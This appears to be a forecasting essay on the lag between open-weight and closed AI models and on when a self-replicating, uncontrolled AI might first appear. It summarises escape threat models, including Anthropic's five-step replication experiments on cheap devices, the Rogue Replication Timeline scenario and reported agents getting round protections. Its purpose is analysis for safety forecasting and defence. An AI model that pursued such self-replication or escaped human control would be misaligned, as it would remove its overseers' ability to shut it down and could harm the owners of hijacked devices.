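People can also improve the harness and leave the weights alone, as the team behind the Toronto worm did.

Air and colleagues did not adapt their harnesses to the task or fine-tune the models, so their results could be improved. Half of the attempts in which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B broke in successfully then failed at the handover to the second agent. If a better harness had started that agent every time, and the remaining steps had gone as well as before, the success rate would have risen from 19% to 38%. Air and colleagues also cite work by AISLE, a security company, in which small open-weight models with well-designed harnesses matched the best closed models on some hacking tasks.

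OpenAI's changes to the harness for gpt-oss-120b helped very little by comparison. The benefit of such changes probably depends on why a model fails. It is easier for software to make sure that a second agent starts than to stop a model from abandoning a good plan.

Better harnesses also help closed models, so they may produce a capable closed model sooner without shortening the lag. But an old open-weight model remains available to anyone who later builds a better harness for it, whereas a developer can withdraw an old closed model. A test on release day therefore gives only a lower bound on what an open-weight model can do, and a forecaster who treats the result as final will tend to predict too late a date.

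### The size of each correction

| Correction | Effect on the date | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes the weights after announcing the model | Later | Up to two weeks |
| Setting up the model | Later | Hours to days |
| Hardware, if a launcher pays for a large server | None | 0 |
| Hardware, if the system has to run on one gaming processor | Later | 3 to 9 months |
| Waiting for a launch | Later | Unknown, perhaps weeks to years |
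| Further training by outsiders | Earlier | 0 to 2 months, more if a new method appears |
| Better harnesses | Earlier | Unknown, possibly several months |

A forecaster can't just add up the rows, because some depend on each other. Someone with $39,000 a month to spend can run the strongest open-weight model as soon as it comes out, but few people may have the money and also be willing to give up control. A model that fits on a gaming processor arrives months later, but many more people could launch it, so the wait for a launch should be shorter.

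## What could shorten or lengthen the lag?

A forecast depends on the lag when a closed model crosses the replication threshold, which may differ from today's average. The lag shrinks when open-weight developers can learn from closed models or when closed developers slow down. It grows when open-weight developers run short of computing power, lose access to closed models or stop publishing their best weights. Several of the forces that lengthen it grew stronger in late 2026, but measurements don't yet show a clear increase in the lag.

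### Training on a closed model's answers

A developer can distill its own model, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into a smaller Qwen model, or it can train on answers collected from another company's closed model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from Claude for this purpose, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

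In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces such a disadvantage several-fold but doesn't remove it. The evidence is patchy. Qwen models distilled from R1 reached scores on GPQA Diamond that would otherwise have taken several times more computing, and scores on a mathematics benchmark that would have taken at least a hundred times more. Results that differ this much are a poor guide to the effect on general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

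scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, finds that Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but it is also easier to follow than to lead, and the companies may have trained their models for the kinds of task in the index. scaling01 also selected the two fastest-growing Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, for the comparison.

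Distillation probably shortens the lag on replication less than the lag on exam questions. Distilled models tend to do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. To reason well in many different settings, a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer can't replace just by collecting a stronger model's answers. An AI system that has to keep itself running for weeks depends heavily on this training.

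### Blocking distillation

Closed developers have started to make distillation harder. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against it, and several companies now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is struggling with these measures. It suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow from 3–6 months to as much as 9 months, but gives no calculation for that figure.

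A company can also withhold a model from most customers. Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so other developers can't buy its answers. Even so, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on a benchmark of Chrome browser flaws. Z.ai may have learned from Claude Fable 5, a closely related model that Anthropic put on general sale in June, or may have needed no help. Either way, withholding a model doesn't guarantee a long lag on every skill.

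### The spread of methods and staff

Open-weight developers also catch up by copying ideas. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

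Copying has a minimum delay. Epoch AI points out that even a developer who understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model, which might take three months. In practice, developers must also find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their need for research.

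Methods also spread to and from open-weight developers when staff change companies. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, and others move from smaller organisations to the richest ones. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Closed developers can also study the research and models that open-weight developers publish. The spread of methods keeps the lag from growing very long, but there is little reason to expect it to eliminate the lag.

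### Computing power

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, and US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Many have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia instead. In late 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on such rentals, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai postponed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to Chinese-made chips from Huawei, which are much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

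An April 2026 Epoch AI analysis found that the gap in computing between the leading open and closed models had grown, though not dramatically. The analysis considered the gap between American and Chinese companies unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. The gap could even grow, since American companies were building data centres on an enormous scale. Chinese companies may still smuggle chips, find new places to rent them or eventually make better ones. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap in ability may be widening.

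Closed developers could gain a further advantage by using their best models to speed up their own research. In April, Epoch AI considered this effect noticeable at most, but expected it to matter more within a few years. Faster research would lengthen the lag even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

Export controls don't restrict American developers of open-weight models. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that Ergo was 175 days behind at release on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Two days later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind. If Chinese developers had kept their newest models closed, the lag on this index would have been up to six months instead of three.

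### Developers that stop publishing their best weights

The lag depends on whichever developer publishes the strongest weights. If one company stops publishing its weights, the lag therefore changes little as long as another is close behind, but it could grow suddenly if several stop together.

For years, Meta released the weights of its Llama models. But it never released those of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and in 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Meta had said in April that it planned to offer open versions of its new models "eventually".

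By November 2026, Alibaba had also pulled back, launching the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This matters for replication because all four open-weight models in the Palisade tests were Qwen models. But those were small or medium-sized, and Alibaba still publishes the weights of models that size, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8.

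Money is one reason to keep a model closed. RedMonk finds that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than for safety checks. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said in 2025 that open-weight models cost a great deal to develop and often lack a clear business model, though Amazon published the open-weight model Ergo a year later. Cloud companies can earn money by hosting open-weight models, and Nvidia publishes models partly to sell more chips, so some developers will probably keep publishing weights even if start-ups can't afford to.

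### China's proposed export controls

The Chinese government could do more than any single company to lengthen the lag. In July 2026 it talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In a speech later that month, President Xi Jinping called for both more open source and "security and controllability", as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Some observers took the speech as a decision in favour of open release, but Webster thinks the government has not settled how to balance the two.

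On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and restrict the export of the weights of very large or leading models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include 2 trillion parameters, 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training and a place among the world's top ten models. Reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on data that China classes as "important" for the restriction to apply. The Commerce Ministry says its aims include keeping AI under human control.

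The draft may still leave room for open-weight models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. Public consultation ended on 15 November. For now, companies must register certain exports in advance, including sales and licences of the technology to foreigners, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This interim rule did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although the model's 2.8 trillion parameters put it well above the proposed threshold.

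### Other limits on release

The United States and Europe do less to restrict open-weight releases. In July the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and threatened to impose sanctions and ban American companies from using Chinese models. More than 200 companies signed a letter opposing limits on open models. A ban would reduce the Chinese developers' income, but it wouldn't remove weights from the internet. The White House's voluntary framework for checking the hacking ability of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). The European Union's code of practice advises developers to take safety measures before releasing any general-purpose model, but it is voluntary (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

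A single cautious developer can't lengthen the lag much. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

Several Chinese developers now limit one kind of ability instead of withholding the whole model. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the offensive hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If others follow, the lag on hacking could grow while the lag on general ability stays the same or shrinks. That would hold back systems that take over other people's machines more than systems that rent them.

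Such limits may not last once outsiders have the weights, depending on how the developer reduced the ability. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are available on Hugging Face. Restoring an ability that the developer left out or trained away may be much harder, since OpenAI achieved little when it tried to improve gpt-oss-120b's hacking.

### Pauses and withheld models

Some closed developers paused work or withheld models in August and September 2026. A pause in training slows the closed frontier and gives open-weight developers time to catch up. Withholding a finished model shortens only the measured lag, because the developer still has the model and can use it. In both cases the lag can shrink without any open-weight model arriving sooner.

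In July scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, given the legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities. scaling01 predicted that talk of catching up would stop once Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 came out. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on the Progress Index 64 days later, which counts against the prediction, at least on general ability. The lag had been 95 days for Kimi K3, so it shrank after the pauses, but two releases are too few to tell whether the pauses were the reason.

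A long pause could also slow open-weight developers, who would have no new closed models to distil or imitate. They would have to make more of the advances themselves, with much less computing power than closed developers have.

### Models that exist only inside companies

Measuring the lag from public release dates understates it, because companies finish and use models before they sell them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement and three and a half months before Fable 5 went on sale.

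Amazon's Ergo shows how much difference this can make. Its lag of 175 days runs from the release of Fable 5, the first public model with a score at least as high. scaling01 estimates ECI scores of 160 for Fable 5 and 161 for Mythos Preview. If the version that Anthropic's staff had in February was equally good, Ergo was 280 days behind the first model at its level. On the day of Ergo's release, Anthropic and its rivals may also have had unreleased models that were better than any model on sale.

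Safety testing can lengthen this hidden period. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, and that this could add another month to the true lag. Cloutier and colleagues, replying to a similar point, say long delays are not new. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5 was released, which is about half the delay for GPT-4. Judging by those two cases, the hidden period has not grown, so it can't explain why the public lag has fallen since 2023.

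### Sudden jumps

A lag measured from past models may not hold after an unusually large advance. AISI found that open-weight models had kept up with the rapid progress in hacking up to February 2026, but could not say whether they would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

scaling01 tried to estimate the wait directly by extending each developer's ECI trend. In July Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but the trends implied that Moonshot would need 8.6 months from April to match Mythos Preview, and Z.ai 8.8 months. The trend for the best Chinese models as a group gave 11 months.

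Early results for open-weight models are somewhat better than these forecasts. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index in November, so an open-weight model had probably reached the general level of Mythos Preview within seven months. The comparison is rough because the forecast used a different index. It is also weak evidence about hacking ability, which Moonshot had deliberately reduced.

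Cloutier and colleagues think the lag moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out how and catch up. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, kept its lead over open-weight models for 8.5 months, and Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents, kept its lead for 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. But there have been only three eras, and the 4.8 months would be six if they had started from GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests. If replication requires another new approach, forecasters should expect the lag to be longer at first than the recent average.

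### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

| Source | What it compares | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| Epoch AI | General ability, ECI | About 3 months (average from 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues | First closed model of an era | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8 months (agents) |
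| Raschka | General ability, Progress Index | 130 days (DeepSeek R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |

AISI's finding that the lag narrowed and Epoch's finding that it widened slightly can both be right, because the two organisations compare different periods and test different skills. AISI compares 2026 with most of 2025, while Epoch's earlier average also includes 2024, when the lag briefly fell to zero. The skills AISI tests are closer to those replication requires, but its result rests on only a few models. Barry used different hacking tests in October and found a lag of six to seven months, at the top of AISI's range, so there is no sign that the narrowing has continued.

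The measured lag depends on which tests are used, even when they cover similar skills. DeepSeek's updated R1 caught up with o1-preview on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but not on WeirdML. Test makers also tend to run more closed models than open ones. *How far behind are open models*, the comparison of 17 benchmarks, warns that this gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold by luck, which makes the lag look longer.

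Changes to an index's tests can also change the measured lag. Artificial Analysis recently revised its Intelligence Index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new parts. Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores 47 on that index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, although the Progress Index puts Kimi only three months behind. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had already doubted an earlier version of the Intelligence Index that seemed to show open models closer than ever. He expects open models to stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful.

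The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it falls when a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows by a day each day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag rose from 64 days to 93 in its first month, and that 29-day increase is about as large as the difference between Epoch's two averages.

For these reasons, extending a recent trend is risky. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was still three months behind on the Progress Index.

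## How much does the lag move the expected date?

If the first uncontrolled AI system runs on an open-weight model, each extra month of lag delays it by about a month, so a lag of twelve months instead of four delays it by about eight months. That is less than the uncertainty about when a closed model will be capable enough, and the choice of replication threshold can move the date by more than a year. The most detailed published forecast was roughly right about the lag but dated uncontrolled systems to mid-2026, and nobody has publicly identified one from that time.

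### The *Rogue Replication Timeline*

Alvin Ånestrand, who writes the blog *Forecasting AI Futures*, published *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* in May 2025. The story follows *AI 2027* until mid-2026, then describes a world full of "rogue AIs", his term for AIs that copy themselves without human oversight. The first AI capable of this appears in early 2026. The first wave of rogue AIs starts about six months later, when a developer publishes the weights of a model that can do this.

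Ånestrand reasoned in an online comment that rogue AIs will probably trail the best closed models by a few months, because open-weight models do. He did not assume that this lag would hold at every level of ability, and he hoped that even the most reckless companies would hesitate to publish a model as strong as Agent-3, one of the more advanced systems in *AI 2027*.

In the scenario, people start the wave almost as soon as the weights are available. Some do it through carelessness, while others deliberately set the model up to replicate and give it some starting cryptocurrency. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. About 70% try to earn money, and most of these still pay a share to whoever launched them. Another 20%, initially funded by governments, wage cyberwarfare, and 3% have destructive goals.

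Later in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, in February 2027, China steals a closed model, Agent-2, and both China and the United States let copies of it operate by themselves. The weights leak within a month, for example through a cloud company that finds them on its own servers and sells access. Most rogue AIs then switch to Agent-2, and their number reaches about a million. In the comments, Ånestrand put the limit at a few million because Agent-2 needs so much computing power.

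### What had happened by December 2026

The scenario's first two dates are fairly accurate if the threshold is breaking into a weakly protected server and starting a copy there. In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did this in 81% of the attempts it did not refuse. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks and later completed a full replication in a simplified test by Anthropic. On this evidence, the lag was about four months, compared with six in the scenario.

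As far as anyone has reported, the wave itself did not follow. Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* on 9 October that AI systems had already broken out of their test environments and into other people's computers, but he called a full escape "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Later that month, in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, also placed self-replicating models "in the future".

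The closest real events of 2026 each lacked at least one part of the scenario. The University of Toronto's worm ran on an open-weight model, but only inside an isolated network. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark multiplied the success rates of the worm's three steps and got about 37% for a full attack. He found this rate worrying and thought later models could still improve on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could shut them down.

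Such a system could exist without having been reported. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a group of AI agents on Tencent's cloud that tried to get round a map service's protections while working out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent said the agents came from its tests of other companies' models. A loosely organised group of researchers discovered them, and suspects that the internet has other fleets nobody has found. If outsiders find a large company's agents only by chance, they could easily miss a few copies on somebody's rented server.

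They would be less likely to miss 100,000 copies of the kind Ånestrand describes. If each copy rented a processor large enough for Qwen3.6-27B, together they would cost $72 million to $144 million a month. But the number of copies is a poor measure of their power. Anthropic estimates that a network of hijacked devices the size of Kimwolf, a large criminal botnet, could run about 133,000 copies of a small model. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100 processors. At that ratio, 100,000 copies would have at most the power of about 30 H100s, which rent for less than $90,000 a month.

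The forecast therefore failed at the step after the open release, and there are two possible reasons. GLM-5.2 and similar models may still be too weak to survive on the real internet, in which case the true threshold is higher and the lag still matters. Or they may be capable enough, but nobody has yet launched one successfully. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

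### Other dated forecasts

In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether AI models could spread among cheap internet-connected devices, such as unbranded Android TV boxes. The researchers divided replication into five steps: find a device, gain the right to run code on it, transfer the model, get the model running, and repeat the process from that device.

The boxes had one to four gigabytes of memory each, so the researchers had to split Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, across 15 of them. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Its success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84% by the fifth generation when copies left notes for their successors, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to finish this one step and the larger took 71 to 150 hours,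 according to Centrum.cz.

Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete all five steps. It did so on simulated devices with no protection, and it is far too large to run on the real ones. Models small enough for such devices completed many of the individual steps but could not reliably do them all in order. Anthropic expects small models to reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with small self-copying systems possible soon afterwards. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

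Anthropic makes this forecast without using the lag, by extending the trend of small open-weight models directly. This method is better when enough open-weight models have taken the same replication test. Few have, so most forecasters still predict when a closed model will be able to replicate autonomously and then add the lag.

Bailey disputes that the experiments show self-replication. He told Engadget that a worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas Anthropic spread one model over many devices. He also considers the break-in trivial. His objection matters less for a forecast of uncontrolled systems, because a model spread over 15 boxes in 15 homes has no single off switch. But it does matter for the expected date, because a copy that needs 15 working devices can be lost when one owner unplugs a box, unless the system can replace the missing part.

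Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told the same outlet that he would have picked the summer of 2027 as the time to really worry, but that Anthropic might know more than he did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year or less. According to The Korea Times, his warning raised eyebrows among security specialists.

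*the next ecology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts self-replicating weights by the end of 2027. Its author considers the open-weight Kimi K3 already good enough to be a threat and thinks the remaining question is when it will become cheap enough to run. The author also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting service, which found late 2027 plausible. This is one person's estimate, partly based on a single automated answer.

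| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date | Role of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ånestrand | May 2025 | First wave of rogue AIs | Mid-2026 | The wave starts with an open release |
| Amodei | September 2026 | AI able to build a persistent botnet across the internet | By about September 2027 | Not specified |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | Small models able to replicate | End of 2026 | Extends the trend of small open-weight models |
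| Canal | October 2026 | Time to be "really worried" | Summer 2027 | Responds to Anthropic's forecast |
| *the next ecology* | 2026 | Self-replicating weights | End of 2027 | Names Kimi K3 |

These dates can't simply be averaged, because Anthropic's is for an ability and Ånestrand's is for a wave of working systems. Forecasts of general AI progress are even harder to use. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a set of questions that Ånestrand moderates, gives an estimate of April 2028 for AIs that can write programs that can themselves program AIs, but a system could replicate well before or well after that.

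### The calculation

For a system that runs on an open-weight model, the expected date is

closed crossing + lag + wait after release.

The closed crossing is the date when a closed model reaches the replication threshold. The wait is the time from the publication of the first capable open weights to the first uncontrolled system, including the time to find hardware and someone to launch it. A closed model could also become uncontrolled if someone steals its weights or if it copies them out itself. The forecast is for the first uncontrolled system, whether its weights are open or closed.

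Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model crosses the threshold in March 2027 and that the wait is three months. A lag of four months matches the lowest common estimates for 2026, seven months is close to the estimates for skills related to replication, and twelve months was the usual estimate in 2024.

| Assumed lag | Open-weight model crosses | First uncontrolled system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | July 2027 | October 2027 |
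| 7 months | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| 12 months | March 2028 | June 2028 |

These dates assume that the closed model goes on sale in March 2027. If it only starts working inside the company that month and goes on sale four months later, every date in the table also moves four months later.

Adding a month to the wait moves the expected date as much as adding a month to the lag. A forecaster who is sure that the lag is seven months but can't say whether the wait will be one month or two years hasn't narrowed the date very much.

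### The lag compared with the threshold

A lag in months can also be expressed as a difference in ability. If time horizons double every four months, then the difference is

2^(lag ÷ 4).

With a lag of four months, the best closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the open-weight model can. With a lag of seven months, it can handle tasks 3.4 times as long, and with a lag of twelve months, 8 times as long.

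The same formula converts a disagreement about the threshold into months. Suppose one forecaster thinks a system can establish itself if it can do tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and another thinks it needs to manage 32-hour tasks, a difference of a factor of eight. Even if they agree on everything else, their dates will be twelve months apart, the same gap as if one had assumed no lag and the other a lag of a year.

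Slower progress makes the threshold matter more. In the study of hacking tasks, time horizons doubled every 5.7 months. At that speed, an eightfold disagreement about the threshold moves the expected date by 17 months, while a seven-month lag still delays it by only seven.

Disagreements this large are realistic, because the results of replication tests already vary widely with what the tests require. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from September 2024, could copy itself to a computer it already had access to. Open-weight models that could break into a weak server had appeared by May 2026, about 20 months later. No open-weight model has yet been shown to survive on the internet while people try to remove it. Most estimates of the lag in 2026 are shorter than that 20-month gap, at three to ten months.

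Time horizons are a rough guide to when AI could replicate autonomously. Replication may be held up by the lack of one particular skill, such as hiding from a security team, and a model that handles longer tasks may not be better at that skill.

### How uncertain the date is

Forecasters are much less sure about when closed models will be able to replicate autonomously than about how far open-weight models lag behind them. For example, according to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that can take over a company's coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single update. Coding is a different ability from replication, but the change was larger than any recent estimate of the lag.

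Standard deviations, which measure how widely the possible dates spread around the average, make the comparison exact. Assume a standard deviation of 12 months for the closed crossing and 3 months for the lag. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up:

√(12² + 3²) = √153 ≈ 12.4 months.

Even a perfect measurement of the lag would only reduce the forecast's standard deviation from 12.4 to 12 months.

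The lag still matters because it moves the whole forecast. With the same assumed closed crossing of March 2027, and errors that follow a bell curve, the chance that an open-weight model crosses the threshold by December 2027 is about 66% with an average lag of four months, 56% with seven and 40% with twelve. That difference would matter to somebody deciding whether to prepare this year or next.

The lag also becomes more important as the closed crossing gets nearer. If a closed model passed a convincing replication test tomorrow, the date of the closed crossing would no longer be uncertain. The standard deviation for the open crossing would fall from 12.4 months to 3, and the remaining uncertainty would all come from the lag. Better measurements of the lag are therefore worth preparing now, even though they barely improve a forecast made today.

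### When theft comes first

While the world waits for an open-weight model, somebody might steal a capable closed one. Assume a 2% chance of this each month. The chance of at least one theft during the lag is

1 − 0.98^(lag in months),

which gives 8% for four months, 13% for seven and 22% for twelve. Nobody knows the true monthly chance.

Theft slightly reduces the delay gained from a longer lag. If every theft immediately led to an uncontrolled system, the average delay after the closed crossing would be 3.9 months with a four-month lag and 10.8 months with a twelve-month lag, so eight more months of lag would add about seven months of delay. The actual reduction is probably smaller because, as Banerjee argues, most thieves would want to keep a stolen model to themselves.

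The monthly chance of theft may not stay constant either, because a longer lag makes a closed model more valuable to steal. If the chance rose to 4% a month because open-weight models were a year behind, the risk of a theft over that year would be 39% instead of 22%. A leak would also shorten the lag for everyone else. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the spread of Agent-2 reduces the leading company's advantage over its competitors to two months.

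### When the closed crossing and the lag move together

The uncertainty calculation treats the closed crossing and the lag as independent, but they probably aren't. For example, if an unexpected advance moves the closed crossing from March 2027 to December 2026, open-weight developers might need ten months to catch up instead of seven because they had no warning. The open crossing would then still happen in October 2027. A forecaster who moved the closed date but kept the average lag would predict July 2027, three months too early.

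A jump in closed models' capabilities does not always lengthen the lag. GLM-5.3, for example, quickly came close to matching Mythos Preview on browser flaws. How much a jump changes the date when open-weight models can replicate autonomously depends on how much their developers learn from closed models. If they mostly follow closed models, an early date for closed models leads to an early date for open ones, but if they advance mostly by their own efforts, the open-weight date hardly depends on what closed developers do.

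When early crossings tend to go with long lags, the errors partly cancel, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers the standard deviation from 12.4 to 10.8 months. A general slowdown has the opposite effect, because closed models cross later and open-weight models then take longer to make up the same difference in ability. A correlation of +0.5 raises the standard deviation to 13.7 months. The correlation is another invented number, but over this range it changes the spread far more than the lag's own uncertainty does.

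### Time for defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. If they do, the replication threshold rises during the lag, so an AI system that would have survived in March may not survive in October.

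The effect can be large. Assume that the task length models can handle doubles every four months, while better defences double the length of task that replication requires every twelve months. The open-weight model has to make up the original lag and the rise in the threshold since then. The time from the closed crossing to the open one becomes

lag ÷ (1 − 4/12) = 1.5 × lag.

Each month of lag now delays the open crossing by a month and a half. A lag of seven months becomes a delay of ten and a half, which moves the crossing from October 2027 to January 2028. Lags of four and twelve months become delays of six and eighteen. If defences improved as fast as the models, an open-weight model would never catch up, which is a simple version of Kokotajlo's argument that advanced closed systems will keep weaker open ones in check.

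Real defences won't improve evenly. A bank with its own security team can use the time to prepare, but an uncontrolled system only needs machines that nobody looks after. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over routers and cameras and disrupted much of the internet. Nine years later the Kimwolf botnet controlled more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews. Seven months is very little time to replace hardware like this.

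Some measures don't depend on the owners. Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and restrict their access to a short list of safe websites, which worked well against Mirai. It also cites a British law against easily guessed default passwords. Bailey told Engadget that defending against AI worms looks much like ordinary security work, and that even misbehaving agents will struggle against well-protected devices. This supports the idea that the threshold can rise, though he also says people keep forgetting the lessons of earlier attacks.

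Defenders also need access to the closed model. When a company keeps its best model to itself or offers it to only a few partners, everyone else has less time to prepare than the lag suggests. Publishing security fixes also carries a risk, because GLM-5.3 can turn some of them into attacks on machines that haven't been updated.

A commenter on the *Rogue Replication Timeline* suggested that a closed developer could also use its lead by having its stronger model check whether a newly released open model was misaligned or whether terrorists could retrain it. If so, the developer could lobby for a ban on open models. The check might influence later releases, but people would already have downloaded the weights of the model it examined.

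A lag helps defenders only if somebody uses the time for defence, and a company's lead can discourage it from doing so. *the next ecology* argues that a company a year ahead has some time to deal with problems, but may be reluctant to use it for fear of losing the lead.

### If open-weight models are already capable enough

If an open-weight model has already crossed the threshold, the formula gives a date in the past. The lag then no longer matters, and the date depends on hardware, launches and defences. Using the illustrative figures for when a closed model crosses the threshold, the chance that an open-weight model had crossed it by December 2026 is 29% with an average lag of four months, 21% with seven and 11% with twelve.

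GLM-5.2 is the best evidence that an open-weight model has already crossed the threshold. It completed Anthropic's test from start to finish, though The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Someone who believes that the real internet contains enough unprotected machines with suitable hardware could reasonably count this result as crossing the threshold. An open-weight model would then have crossed it in June 2026, and a forecaster could learn nothing about the date from a closed model released in 2027.

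The months since June are themselves evidence. Suppose a forecaster thought in June that there was a 50% chance that GLM-5.2 was good enough, and that a good enough model would produce a noticeable uncontrolled system with a probability of 10% each month. Six months without one would then have a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%, if the model was good enough, and 100% if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should lower the 50% to

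0.53 ÷ (0.53 + 1) ≈ 35%.

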